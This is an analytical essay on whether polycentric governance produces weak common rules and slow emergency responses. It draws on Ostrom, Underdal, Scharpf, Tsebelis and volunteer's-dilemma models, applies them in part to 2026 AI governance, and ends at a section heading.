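# Weak Common Policy and Slow Emergency Response in Polycentric Governance

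## What polycentric governance is and how response time is measured

In polycentric governance, several formally independent decision centres govern overlapping matters and adjust to one another. A decision centre is any body that can make and carry out its own decisions on those matters, such as a state, a regulator or a company. The police departments of a large urban area form such an arrangement, as do the countries that limit greenhouse gases and the companies and governments that control advanced AI. Critics say the centres agree only on weak common rules and react too late when a danger spreads quickly. Defenders answer that a single authority also has delays, and that one centre among many can act without waiting for the rest. The two sides often have different arrangements in mind, and judging whether a response is too late requires a way to measure response time.

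### Where the idea comes from

The concept of polycentric governance entered political science through a dispute about American cities. In the 1950s a metropolitan area typically had many governments of different sizes, and reformers wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), two political scientists and an economist, reported that reformers called this arrangement a "crazy-quilt pattern" and took a single dominant centre, also called "Gargantua", as the ideal. The three scholars doubted this diagnosis. They applied the word "polycentric" to "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other", and treated it as an empirical question whether those centres also worked together as a system. The centres might do so by competing, by making contracts and joint undertakings, or by taking their conflicts to a central mechanism such as a court. A polycentric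 arrangement can therefore contain a central body, provided that body does not command all the others. The political scientist Michael McGinnis does not include good order in the definition, because nobody can presume it in advance.

In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) returned to the definition a decade later and concluded that he and his co-authors had neglected rules. He took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi the idea of an order in which many elements adjust to one another "within a general system of rules" while each acts independently. In a market, for instance, buyers and sellers choose for themselves, but their trade depends on property and contract law. In a polycentric government, many offices each have limited powers to make, enforce and change law, and none has a final monopoly on legitimate force. Ostrom set three conditions for such a system to be efficient: units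 of government that match the scale of the problems they handle, cooperation on joint tasks, and some way to resolve conflicts between units.

Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, extended the concept from cities to the climate. Her units include families, firms, local and national governments, and international regimes, and each has considerable independence to make rules in its own domain. Private companies therefore count as decision centres, which matters a good deal for AI. According to *Examining Governance Situations Using a Polycentricity Lens*, most actual polycentric arrangements combine units that work at different levels or perform different functions.

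Police services are the standard example. Vincent Ostrom pointed out that the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local police, because the agencies offer different services to different communities. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area, and never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to citizens. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, they rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people. For support services such as radio communication and crime laboratories, however, having a small number of producers was associated with higher efficiency. These findings are good evidence against the belief that many centres mean chaos. But they are weak evidence about a danger that crosses every boundary within days, because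 they concern routine local work, where most of the benefit of a patrol stays in the neighbourhood.

### Acting alone, deciding jointly and taking orders

Suppose three neighbouring towns each have a police department, and one gang of burglars works in all three. The towns could organise their response in any of three ways:

- **Independent action.** Each chief decides on patrols for one town and needs nobody else's consent. The chiefs may still watch and copy one another.
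- **Joint decision.** The towns adopt a common patrol plan, but only if all three chiefs agree to it. Each chief is then a veto player, meaning a participant whose consent is necessary to change the existing policy.
- **Single authority.** A regional commander can order all three departments to act, whether or not their chiefs agree.

Governance arrangements differ in whose consent an action needs before it takes effect, and real systems have different rules for different matters. Vincent Ostrom took the United States Constitution as his model of a polycentric order. Under it, the branches of government act independently on some matters and can veto each other's actions on others.

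Writing on climate policy shows how easily the categories can be confused. *Governing Climate Change Polycentrically* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) defines the opposite of a polycentric system as a monocentric one, controlled by a single unitary power. It says that pure cases are hard to find in climate policy, and that the closest is probably the Kyoto Protocol, with its binding treaty targets for emissions. Yet no unitary power enforced those targets. The book notes that they were unenforceable in practice, and the United States and Canada abandoned the treaty. By the test of consent, Kyoto was a joint decision among states. Its failings are therefore evidence against joint decision, and much weaker evidence about a true central authority or about centres that act alone.

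Critics' charge of weak policy is mainly about joint decisions, because a common rule that needs everyone's consent can be no stricter than the least willing participant will accept (a lowest-common-denominator policy). Centres that act alone don't have to agree on a common rule, but they can still end up with weak rules. Jordan and colleagues raise the possibility of a "race to the bottom", in which jurisdictions lower their standards to attract investment.

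The criticism that polycentric governance is slow applies to independent action as well as joint decisions. Bargaining takes time, and critics have long called the United Nations climate regime too slow to produce results. Independent centres can also be late, because each has to notice the danger and decide what to do, and some prefer to wait until others act. Elinor Ostrom observed that many of those whose behaviour would have to change to limit warming were waiting for a global agreement first. They could have acted without one. A single authority avoids the bargaining and the waiting, but it has delays of its own.

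### The four parts of response time

Response time is the time from the start of a hazard to effective action against it. It has four parts:

T = detection + reporting + decision + execution

In the burglary example, detection ends when somebody notices that a gang is at work. Reporting ends when that knowledge reaches someone with the power to act on it. Decision ends when that person chooses a measure. Execution ends when the measure works and the burglaries stop increasing, so response time includes any delay in carrying out the order.

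Splitting response time into parts is useful because different bodies often control different parts. A company may be the first to notice a fault in its product while only a regulator can order a recall. Reporting between them may then take longer than anything either does internally. A reform that shortens one part can also lengthen another. If three chiefs hand their powers to a regional commander, decisions may be faster, but reports from the street may take longer to reach the person deciding.

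People usually learn when a hazard began only after the event, so many published response times start at detection and leave out the time before it, which may be the longest part. The parts can also overlap, as when a company starts fixing a fault before it has finished reporting it, and adding them together then overstates the total. Each centre also has its own response time, and whether the first or the last centre to act matters more depends on the hazard.

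### What a delay costs

Suppose harm doubles every *d* days for as long as nobody acts effectively. If it stands at H₀ when the delay begins, then after T days it stands at

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/d)

The exponent T/d is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. A 14-day delay contains seven doublings if harm doubles every 2 days, two if it doubles every week, and less than a quarter of one if it doubles every 60 days.

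| Doubling time | Harm after 7 days | Harm after 14 days | Days until harm is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 11-fold | 128-fold | 7 |
| 7 days | 2-fold | 4-fold | 23 |
| 60 days | 1.1-fold | about 1.2-fold | 199 |

The same two-week delay is therefore disastrous in one case and barely noticeable in another. A hazard is fast if its harm grows substantially within the time that institutions normally take to decide, so whether it counts as fast depends on the institution as well as the hazard. A danger that doubles every 60 days is slow for a police chief, but over the 720 days that a treaty conference needs, it would double twelve times and grow about 4,100-fold if growth continued that long.

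The parts of the delay add up in the exponent, so their effects on harm multiply, and a day saved in reporting reduces harm as much as a day saved in decision. In an invented example, harm doubles every 2 days and a 14-day response consists of 5 days of detection, 4 of reporting, 3 of decision and 2 of execution. Deciding instantly would cut the final harm from 128 times its initial level to about 45 times. That is a large reduction, but 5.5 of the 7 doublings would remain because the other three parts take 11 days. A comparison between one centre and many should therefore count all four parts, though people on both sides tend to discuss only the decision.

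The formula also shows the value of a partial measure. Suppose a step taken on day 3 does not stop the harm but lengthens its doubling time from 2 days to 7. By day 14 the harm has grown about 8-fold. It would have grown 128-fold if nothing had been done until a complete remedy on day 14.

The model is crude, though. Real doubling times lengthen as epidemics run out of people to infect and computer worms run out of vulnerable machines. Some harms happen all at once, and a response that arrives afterward prevents nothing, however quick it was. The formula works best in the early phase of a spreading danger, when delay also affects the outcome most.

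### Who can order what in AI governance

At the end of 2026 the main decision centres for AI are the developers, the government safety institutes, the US states, the US federal government, the European Union, China and several international forums. Developers have the most direct control because they can withdraw, restrict or alter the models they run, but they cannot give orders to competitors. Safety institutes test models and advise. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with Anthropic on a new safeguard during a shutdown in June (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls*, 2026). Neither it nor Britain's AI Security Institute can order a company to withdraw a model. US states can pass laws that bind developers and enforce them in court, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*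 (Keith, 2026) describes them as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The federal government can use export controls, as it did on 12 June, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service offered to the public in China. International forums, such as the AI summits that began in 2023, can publish declarations and recommendations but cannot give orders to developers or states.

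Most of these centres act independently of one another. Of the actions listed, the Commerce Department's order comes closest to that of a single authority, but it relied on an export rule that was not designed for shutting down models. The order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably verify every user's nationality in real time, so, as The Tech Portal reported, it suspended both models for all users worldwide. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have dedicated authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

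The US government also relies on companies' consent. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to such oversight becoming the permanent default, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). In September, six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for outside reviews and internal checks. The accord is voluntary and seems to carry no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

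Politicians in the United States are still arguing over which arrangement to have. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which would move those matters from many centres to one. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws survive and keep the states as independent centres above a common minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) sets out both versions. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whom Keith quotes, objected to a three-year limit on state action by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," which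 fits the growth formula well.

Reporting of AI failures to federal agencies is also unsettled. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, without specifying its authority. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its tasks include reviewing how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures. The group has 120 days to deliver its first report on the risks and the role the federal government should play.

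## The argument that shared policy falls to what the least willing centre accepts

Critics give several easily confused reasons for expecting weak policy when there are many centres. One is that a reluctant centre can veto a new common rule. Another is that changing an existing rule also requires consent, so an outdated rule can stay in force long after most centres want a different one. A third is regulatory competition, which involves no bargaining and which critics fear will cause a race to the bottom. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one problem can cause another.

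Suppose five decision centres are considering how much testing a product needs before anyone may sell it. Strictness runs upwards from 0, which means no rule. The centres prefer strictness 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so call them Centre 2, Centre 4 and so on. Each centre likes a rule less the further the rule is from its preference, and a rule that is too strict by 3 is as bad for it as one that is too weak by 3. The result depends on how the centres decide and on the reversion rule, which is whatever applies if they fail to agree.

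| How the centres decide | If they fail to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, Centre 2 writes the text | No rule (0) | 2 |
| Unanimity, a stricter centre writes the text | No rule (0) | At most 4 |
| Majority votes on successive proposals | No rule (0) | 6 |
| Unanimity | The existing rule of 5 stays | 5 |
| Each centre acts alone | Does not apply | 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 |

### Bargaining over a first rule

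The best-known version of the unanimity argument comes from Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist who studied fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out the three assumptions behind his "law of the least ambitious program" (1980): that international decisions are mostly agreements, which need the consent of every state they apply to; that states choose according to the consequences they expect; and that each state cares only about its own gains. Underdal concluded that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party", provided the parties judge each measure only on its own merits. The law therefore does not cover side payments or deals in which a state gives way on one issue in return for something on another.

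In the example, Centre 2 compares each proposal with having no rule, which is 2 below its preference, so it accepts anything up to 4, which is 2 above. Centre 4 accepts anything up to 8 and the others would go further, so Centre 2 alone sets the upper limit. Where the result falls within that limit depends on who drafts the text. The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, showed that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick, from everything the others would accept, the outcome it likes best. If Centre 2 drafts, it proposes 2, and the others accept because 2 is better than nothing. If Centre 10 drafts, it proposes 4, or slightly less, since Centre 2 gains nothing at exactly 4. The least willing centre may therefore accept a rule twice as strict as the one it wants, which the phrase "lowest common denominator" obscures.

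The ceiling of 4 also holds only if failed talks leave every centre without a rule. Underdal's law instead assumes that each state goes back to deciding for itself. Suppose the centres can do that, and each cares only about its own rule. Centre 2 can then have its preferred 2 without an agreement, so it will reject any common minimum above 2. A minimum of 2 would not constrain any centre, because the other four already exceed it. Unanimity therefore gives the weakest agreements where centres can regulate alone, but the weakness also does least harm there, because the stricter centres keep their own rules.

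Stricter centres keep their own rules only if the agreement allows it. Acting alone, the five centres have an average strictness of 6. A uniform rule of 4 would lower the average to 4, while a common minimum of 4 would leave Centres 6, 8 and 10 where they are and raise the average to 6.4. The same weak standard can therefore weaken policy or strengthen it, depending on whether the agreement forbids centres to go further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced differs in much the same way from the federal floor that Lori Trahan proposed in November.

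Underdal accepted that persuasion, payment or political pressure can move a reluctant party. Hovi and Sprinz cite the Large Combustion Plant Directive, a European law on emissions from power stations and similar plants, which governments negotiated under unanimity in the 1980s. The United Kingdom was the least ambitious member. Other governments compensated its former allies until it stood alone, and it then made concessions. In the example of the centres, a payment worth one step of strictness to Centre 2 would raise the ceiling from 4 to 5. Someone has to fund such payments, however, and Underdal still thought negotiations favour those who oppose new collective action.

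### Changing a rule that already exists

Most bodies that make common rules spend more time amending existing rules than writing new ones. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) examines how unanimity affects such amendments by comparing West German federalism with the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Scharpf identified two conditions, that central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments and that this agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. German experience suggested to him that the first condition tends to produce the second, because governments that must all live under the same rules prefer the safety of a veto even where the law allows a majority to decide.

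Scharpf's main addition concerns the reversion rule, which determines what happens when governments fail to agree. When they are first setting up a joint system, each remains free to act alone, so they join only if they expect to gain. Once the system is running and leaving it is impractical, the existing policy continues if they fail to agree. A single government that still prefers that policy can therefore keep it in place, even as circumstances change and the policy fits them less and less well.

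Suppose the centres in the example already have a common rule of 5. A stricter rule would be worse for Centres 2 and 4, and a weaker one would be worse for Centres 6, 8 and 10, so at least one centre would veto any change. The same is true of any existing rule from 2 to 10. If the rule were 9, four of the five centres would want to relax it, but Centre 10 could stop them. The trap therefore preserves the existing rule, whether strict or weak, and does not prove that common rules must be weak.

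Scharpf's chief European case, the Common Agricultural Policy, was lavish. France wanted its farmers to have access to the whole European market, and Germany wanted to keep its high food prices. The compromise opened the market and set prices near the German level, and a Community fund bought what farmers could not sell. Farmers produced more than people would buy at those prices, and the subsidies grew from just over 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. The governments that paid most, the British and to a lesser extent the German, tried to restrain the spending. They obtained a permissive quota on milk and some changes to exchange rates for farm goods, and Germany then compensated its own farmers with national subsidies.

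Scharpf's idea of a double vulnerability is the part of the argument most relevant to polycentric governance. Governments in a joint system may fail to agree on an effective policy, and they may also have given up the power to act on their own. If the common rule of 5 forbids anything stricter, Centres 8 and 10 cannot return to their own levels of 8 and 10 when a new danger appears. They would have been better placed if they had never joined. This is a serious objection to joint decision-making, but it hardly counts against independent centres, because the damage comes from binding them to a common rule.

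Unanimity doesn't always reduce policy to what the least willing government accepts. Scharpf distinguished bargaining, in which each government defends its own interest, from problem solving, in which governments pursue a common goal and settle the division of costs separately. Problem solving can produce good unanimous decisions, but it needs trust or a shared sense of danger, and both erode easily. Under bargaining, governments often have to buy consent with side payments, which fail when a loss has no price (the loss of national sovereignty, for instance), when nobody can estimate the loss, or when everyone is losing and each government is trying to lose least.

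The arrangement is also hard to reform. Governments under pressure to solve an urgent problem will accept a policy compromise they dislike before they give up a veto, so the decision rule survives each crisis. Scharpf defines the trap as an arrangement whose policies tend to be worse than a unitary government of similar size could achieve, but which every participant with the power to change it prefers to the nearby alternatives.

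In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) generalised the blocking argument to cover presidents, parliaments and coalition parties as well as states. Tsebelis argued that the potential for policy change falls as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions and more united internally. Tsebelis also showed that a veto player whose position lies between those of others is "absorbed", meaning that its veto blocks only what theirs already block. In the example, Centres 4, 6 and 8 could all give up their vetoes and every rule from 2 to 10 would still be frozen. Fifty more centres between 2 and 10 would freeze nothing further, although they would probably make the talks longer. One new centre that preferred 14 would extend the frozen range to 14. For this mechanism, critics should therefore look at how far apart the extremes are rather than count centres.

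Whether freezing a rule is a fault depends on the rule. Tsebelis (2002) is deliberately neutral in *Veto Players*, arguing that people want a system that can change policy quickly if they dislike the existing policy, and one that cannot if they like it. That neutrality is harder to maintain when a danger changes from month to month, because a rule that was right when the centres adopted it may soon be wrong.

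### Centres that weaken their own rules

Regulatory competition can weaken rules even if no centre has a veto over another. Suppose the five centres act alone and firms can move between them. Centres with stricter rules then fear losing firms to Centre 2, which has the laxest. If each stricter centre gives up half of the difference between its preference and the laxest rule, the five end at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the average falls from 6 to 4. No centre proposed this result and four of the five dislike it, but each of the four would make the same concession again because it would lose firms if it alone restored its own rule. If the laxest centre also gains by undercutting the others, it will go below 2 and the rest will follow in a full "race to the bottom".

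Even a weak agreement would help here. On the same assumptions, a common minimum of 4 would put the centres at 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so every rule would be stricter than before. But Centre 2 gains from being the laxest and has no reason to sign. A critic who starts from regulatory competition therefore also has to explain who will compensate or overrule the reluctant party.

West Germany experienced both problems in turn. In the 1960s, as Scharpf recounts, critics of regional policy complained of "ruinous competition" among the Länder, the German states, which tried to attract industry with ever larger subsidies. (This follows the same logic as regulatory competition, except that it raises spending instead of lowering standards.) The constitutional reform of 1969 ended this competition by introducing joint planning and financing by the federal government and the Länder, in regional industrial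 policy among other fields. This gave the governments vetoes over one another, and Scharpf and his colleagues first identified the joint-decision trap in these joint programmes.

The pressure to relax rules also depends on the kind of rule. Scharpf (2010), in *Community and Autonomy in the European Union*, borrowed a distinction from environmental law between rules on products and rules on how firms make them. Free-trade law generally lets a country keep out a harmful product, but not a harmless product made in a polluting factory. A country can therefore apply strict product rules to importers as well as to its own firms, so its firms lose nothing at home. Strict production rules apply only to domestic firms, so importers can undersell them. One would expect competition to weaken production rules more than product rules. Product rules could even become stricter if manufacturers meet the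 standard of the strictest large market everywhere instead of making two versions.

Regulatory competition also requires that firms can move or goods can cross borders, and that governments believe the threat of moving is real. Police departments don't face this pressure because they lose no business if strict enforcement drives burglars to another town. The theory predicts the direction of the pressure, but evidence is needed to establish its strength.

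### Fewer members or a weaker rule

If a group cannot persuade its most reluctant member, the other centres may go ahead without it. They can then agree on a stricter rule, but it applies in fewer places. In the example, where the alternative is no rule, the bargain changes as the least willing members drop out.

| Members | Strictest rule they might agree on | Members × strictness |
|---|---|---|
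| All five centres | 4 | 20 |
| Centres 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Centres 6, 8 and 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Centres 8 and 10 | 10 | 20 |

Leaving out Centre 2 doubles the strictness that the others can reach, because the least willing centre is then Centre 4, which accepts anything up to 8. Leaving out Centre 4 as well adds only 2, because no centre wants more than 10, and it lowers the crude total in the last column. The best size therefore depends on how far the least willing remaining member is from the rest, and dropping an extreme outlier usually helps much more than dropping a member near the middle.

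Hovi and Sprinz found it hard to say which of two such agreements is more ambitious. They call one programme more ambitious than another if it involves more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more authority above the state, other things being equal. This definition cannot rank two agreements when one has more parties and the other has stricter rules. One way to rank them is to multiply the number of parties by the strictness of the rules, as in the table, but this assumes that an extra member is worth the same as a proportionate gain in strictness. That assumption fails for some hazards, because one unprotected centre exposes all the others.

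Underdal's 1998 revision of his law fits this trade-off. Under it, only pivotal parties, those without which the agreement cannot work, have an effective veto. Hovi and Sprinz observe that the United States was not pivotal to the Kyoto Protocol, since the treaty came into force after the US government had repudiated it. By this test, Centre 2 has a veto only if the other four need it. They may need it if firms would move there and the others would then want a weaker rule themselves. The figures in the table leave out that effect, so they probably make the smaller groups look better than they are.

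An agreement can also keep all its members by asking less of some of them. Governments do this with opt-outs, long transition periods and vague wording. If all five centres sign an agreement that exempts Centre 2 from its main duty, that duty binds only four centres, just as it would under the four-member agreement. Centre 2 remains a member, so the others can press it later, but the number of signatures overstates how much the members have promised to do.

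### Where Underdal's law stops holding

Hovi and Sprinz place four limits on the law, the first being that some bodies decide by majority. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, allows a three-fourths majority to adopt amendments when attempts at consensus fail. This limit is narrower in practice because states with the legal power to outvote one another mostly don't, which agrees with Scharpf's observation about German governments. In a database of international environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity and consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of those in use.

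In the example, majority voting replaces the ceiling of 4 with a rule of 6. Centres 6, 8 and 10 vote for 6 against any weaker proposal, and Centres 2, 4 and 6 vote for it against any stricter one. This result depends on the centres being able to keep making proposals. If Centre 10 could put a single take-it-or-leave-it text to the vote, and rejecting it meant having no rule, it could propose 10 and win, because Centres 6 and 8 would also prefer 10 to no rule. Voting on a single dimension has a stable result, but Tsebelis points out that the conditions for a stable result are extremely restrictive when a rule has several dimensions, such as testing and liability. Requiring four votes in five would bring back part of the trap, because no four centres would agree to change an existing rule between 4 and 8.

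The law also assumes that states decide individually if they don't agree. If an existing collective measure stays in force instead, the advantage can pass to the states that most want to keep it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions. Once the sanctions were in force, lifting them needed the same majority and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, works similarly but without a veto. Banning trade in a species takes two-thirds of the votes, and so does ending the ban, so slightly more than a third can preserve it. In the example, the existing rule of 5 stays in place in the same way, because Centre 2 cannot lower it to 2 and Centre 10 cannot raise it.

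Unanimity can even directly favour the more ambitious side when a proposal would weaken cooperation. At the European Union's conference on treaty changes in 1996 and 1997, the United Kingdom led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. One proposal would have made governments liable only for grave and obvious breaches of European law. The proposals failed because they could not win anything near unanimous support. Unanimity would have a similar effect on the five centres if they had inherited a rule of 11, stricter than any of them wants. Centre 10, the most ambitious, would accept nothing below 9, since 9 and 11 are equally far from its preference, so the result would lie between 9 and 11.

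The order of voting is the last of the four limits. Suppose the centres have no rule, decide by unanimity, and are considering two proposals, 2 and 3, both of which every centre prefers to no rule. If they vote on 3 first, Centre 2 vetoes it, knowing that the others will then settle for 2. If they vote on 2 first, a stricter centre vetoes it, and Centre 2 then accepts 3 because the only alternative left is no rule. In both cases, the centres adopt the proposal they vote on last. Hovi and Sprinz use this reasoning to show that the most ambitious programme can prevail under unanimity, provided that nobody can credibly threaten to walk away. However, changing the order of voting cannot take the five centres past 4, because Centre 2 prefers no rule to anything stricter.

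These limits are less reassuring for a new hazard than for an old one. A strict rule is hard to weaken once it exists, but the centres must first adopt it, and Underdal's law describes that step. Where the centres have no common rule, the order of voting can change the result only between 2 and 4. To get a result above 4, they would need majority voting, a payment to Centre 2 or an agreement that excludes Centre 2.

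### Where the joint-decision trap does not hold

Scharpf narrowed his claim in his 2010 introduction. He wrote that the basic model remains valid wherever its institutional conditions are in force, but that those conditions "do not exist everywhere" and, even where they do, will not always lead to deadlock or a compromise on the lowest common denominator. He separated decisions in which member governments keep significant veto powers from decisions that a European body can take without them. The European Central Bank sets monetary policy for the euro area, the European Commission applies competition rules to companies and controls state aid, and the Court interprets European law. Each behaves more like one actor than like a committee of governments, so the trap does not apply to these decisions.

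If the five centres had given such a body the power to set the testing rule, and it chose 7, then 7 would apply whatever Centre 2 thought. The centres would also find the decision hard to reverse. Governments can reverse the Court's interpretation of a European treaty only by amending the treaty, which every member state must ratify. Under the same rule, Centres 8 and 10 would refuse to go below 7. The centres can thus escape the trap by giving a single authority power over a limited matter. This has a political drawback that worried Scharpf a good deal, which is that courts can make policy that no elected majority can correct.

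Scharpf thought the joint-decision trap may also apply to ordinary European legislation, which needs only a qualified majority of governments, because many actors must still agree, including the Commission and the European Parliament. In his 1988 article, he doubted that relaxing unanimity would change much in practice. Tsebelis credits the Single European Act, which brought qualified majority voting into regular use from 1987, with hundreds of new pieces of legislation and a completed single market within five years. Scharpf admitted that he had not foreseen this upsurge, and explained it partly by the Court's power to strike down national barriers to trade when governments could not agree on common standards.

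He also found that governments had more reason to agree on product standards than he had recognised, because all of them want to remove the obstacles to trade that differing standards create. In the example, suppose that having no common rule does each centre extra harm, equal to that of moving one step further from its preference. Centre 2 then accepts anything up to 5 instead of 4. If the harm were great enough, it would accept 6 or beyond under the same voting rule.

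*The EU's Decision Traps*, Gerda Falkner's 2011 edited volume on nine policy areas, describes other ways out. According to Leiren's review, the Commission used the prospect of court action to push governments into agreement. This tactic changes the reversion rule. If the centres expect a court to impose 7 when talks fail, Centre 2 can no longer threaten them with having no rule. Officials also moved a proposal to a more favourable department, and governments split a contested measure into parts that they could pass one at a time. However, Leiren notes that most chapters include only cases in which governments did escape, and that they rarely consider other explanations. The volume is therefore good evidence that such exits exist, but it can't reliably show how often they work.

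Scharpf, who contributed a chapter, kept his model with two amendments. He added the Court and the Commission as strategic actors, and he conceded that governments' preferences cannot be reliably inferred from their economic and institutional interests. The second amendment challenges a basic assumption of the worked example, that the five preferences are fixed. In foreign and security policy, according to Leiren's summary, governments that negotiated daily sometimes went against their initial positions. If Centre 2 came to prefer 3 instead of 2, the strictest first rule possible under unanimity would rise from 4 to 6, the same as under majority voting.

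## The argument that many centres act late and one authority would act sooner

Centres that want the same thing can still act too late. If every centre wants to stop a hazard, any one of them could stop it alone, and none can veto the others, then Underdal's law and the joint-decision trap do not apply. Critics of polycentric governance still expect delay, for four reasons: each centre sees only part of the evidence, nobody is clearly responsible, each centre would rather another bore the burden, and centres that do act may duplicate or spoil each other's work. In their view, a single authority that collected the reports and gave the orders would avoid these problems.

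### Evidence that no single centre has

Suppose ten police departments each record four burglaries in a normal week, and a travelling gang adds two more in each town. Every chief now sees six. If burglaries happen independently, a town that averages four will have six or more by chance in about one week in five, so no chief has much reason for alarm. But the ten towns together have 60 burglaries instead of 40, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in ten years. Somebody who saw all ten reports would have strong evidence in the first week, while a single chief would need ten weeks of the same figures to have evidence as strong.

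This delay occurs in detection, before anyone has a decision to make, and pooling reports saves more time as the number of centres grows. That is a good reason to collect reports in one place, but a weaker reason to put one commander in charge, because ten chiefs who sent their weekly figures to a shared analyst would get the same warning and keep all their powers.

### When everyone expects someone else to report it

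A hazard can also be obvious to many people and still go unreported. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal on a busy street. If another driver phones the authorities, a second call is wasted effort, but if every driver expects another to phone, nobody does. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this problem as a game in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. The members of a group decide simultaneously whether to do something burdensome that benefits them all, and one volunteer is enough.

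A hazard can be more likely to go unreported when more centres see it. Suppose a centre loses 1 by reporting a hazard, and every centre loses 10 if none reports it. A centre is indifferent between reporting and staying silent if there is a one-in-ten chance that none of the others will report. With two centres, each therefore reports 90 per cent of the time, and both stay silent in 1 case in 100. With ten centres, each reports only 23 per cent of the time, and all ten stay silent in nearly 8 in 100.

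Experiments support only part of this argument. People volunteer less often in larger groups, but *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that experiments typically do not find that the job goes undone more often. An experiment by Bergstrom and his colleagues offers one possible explanation. They gave $10 to all but one member of each group and let any of the others give up a small sum to help the one left out. Depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters named the donor, between 15 and 36 per cent of subjects volunteered at the first possible moment, as if they would rather help than leave it to someone else. If 15 per cent of centres did the same, the chance that at least one would act at once would be 28 per cent among two centres and 80 per cent among ten.

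The cost of acting matters a good deal. When Bergstrom and colleagues raised the price of helping from $1 to $4, the share of eager volunteers fell from 22 to 15 per cent among anonymous donors and from 36 to 19 per cent among donors the experimenters would name. These results are fairly reassuring about reporting a hazard, which usually takes little money or effort, but much less so about closing a port or shutting down a profitable service.

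### Waiting for someone else to pay

Each player in Diekmann's game decides once, but in an emergency a centre can also wait to see whether another acts first. Suppose any one of n identical centres can end a hazard by paying c, and every centre loses b per day until one does. If all the centres planned to act on day 3, each would do better to wait slightly longer and let another act. If none ever planned to act, each would do better to act immediately. The only equilibrium in which all the centres behave alike is therefore one where each has the same small chance of acting at any moment.

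The size of that chance follows from a balance. Waiting a little longer costs a centre b per day. It saves the centre c if one of the other n − 1 centres acts in the meantime. The two balance when the others, taken together, act at a rate of b/c per day, so each centre acts at a rate of b/((n − 1)c). All n centres together act at n times that rate, and the average wait is one divided by the result:

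Expected delay = (n − 1)c / (nb)

With c = 10 and b = 1, two centres each have about a 10 per cent chance of acting on any day, and the average delay is 5 days. With ten centres, each has only about a 1 per cent chance, and the average delay is 9 days. Most of the increase in delay comes from the first few additional centres, because the average can never exceed c/b, which is 10 days here. A hundred centres would take 9.9 days on average. Some delays are longer than the average, and with ten centres there is about a one-in-five chance that nobody has acted after two weeks.

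In *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, Shapira and Eshel studied a version in which the players risk death while they wait and the volunteer takes an additional risk to end the threat. They borrow the example of penguins at the edge of the ice, each hoping that another will dive in first and show whether there is a seal. They found that a player's chance of survival does not depend on the number of players, because each becomes less willing to volunteer as the group grows. Similarly, each centre expects to lose 10 in total whether there are two centres or a hundred, so adding centres that could end the hazard gives the existing ones no protection.

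Shapira and Eshel also let the danger of waiting change over time, which weakens the critics' case when hazards grow quickly. A centre whose daily losses are rising has more reason to act. If the loss starts at 1 per day and doubles every two days, ten centres wait 3.4 days on average, compared with 9 days when the loss stays constant. However, this holds only if the centres bear the losses themselves. If the loss stays constant and each centre bears only a tenth of it, because the rest falls on people outside its borders or on another company's customers, the average delay rises from 9 days to 90.

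The waiting game also has equilibria with no delay. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) showed that for every player there is an equilibrium in which that player volunteers immediately and the others rely on that player to do so. It also showed that if the players have limited time and know one another's costs and benefits, normally only one outcome remains, in which the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost acts at once, other things being equal. The delay therefore comes from uncertainty about who will act, as well as from unwillingness to volunteer. An authority could remove the uncertainty by naming a centre, and so could a custom that everybody knows.

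### When each centre knows only its own costs

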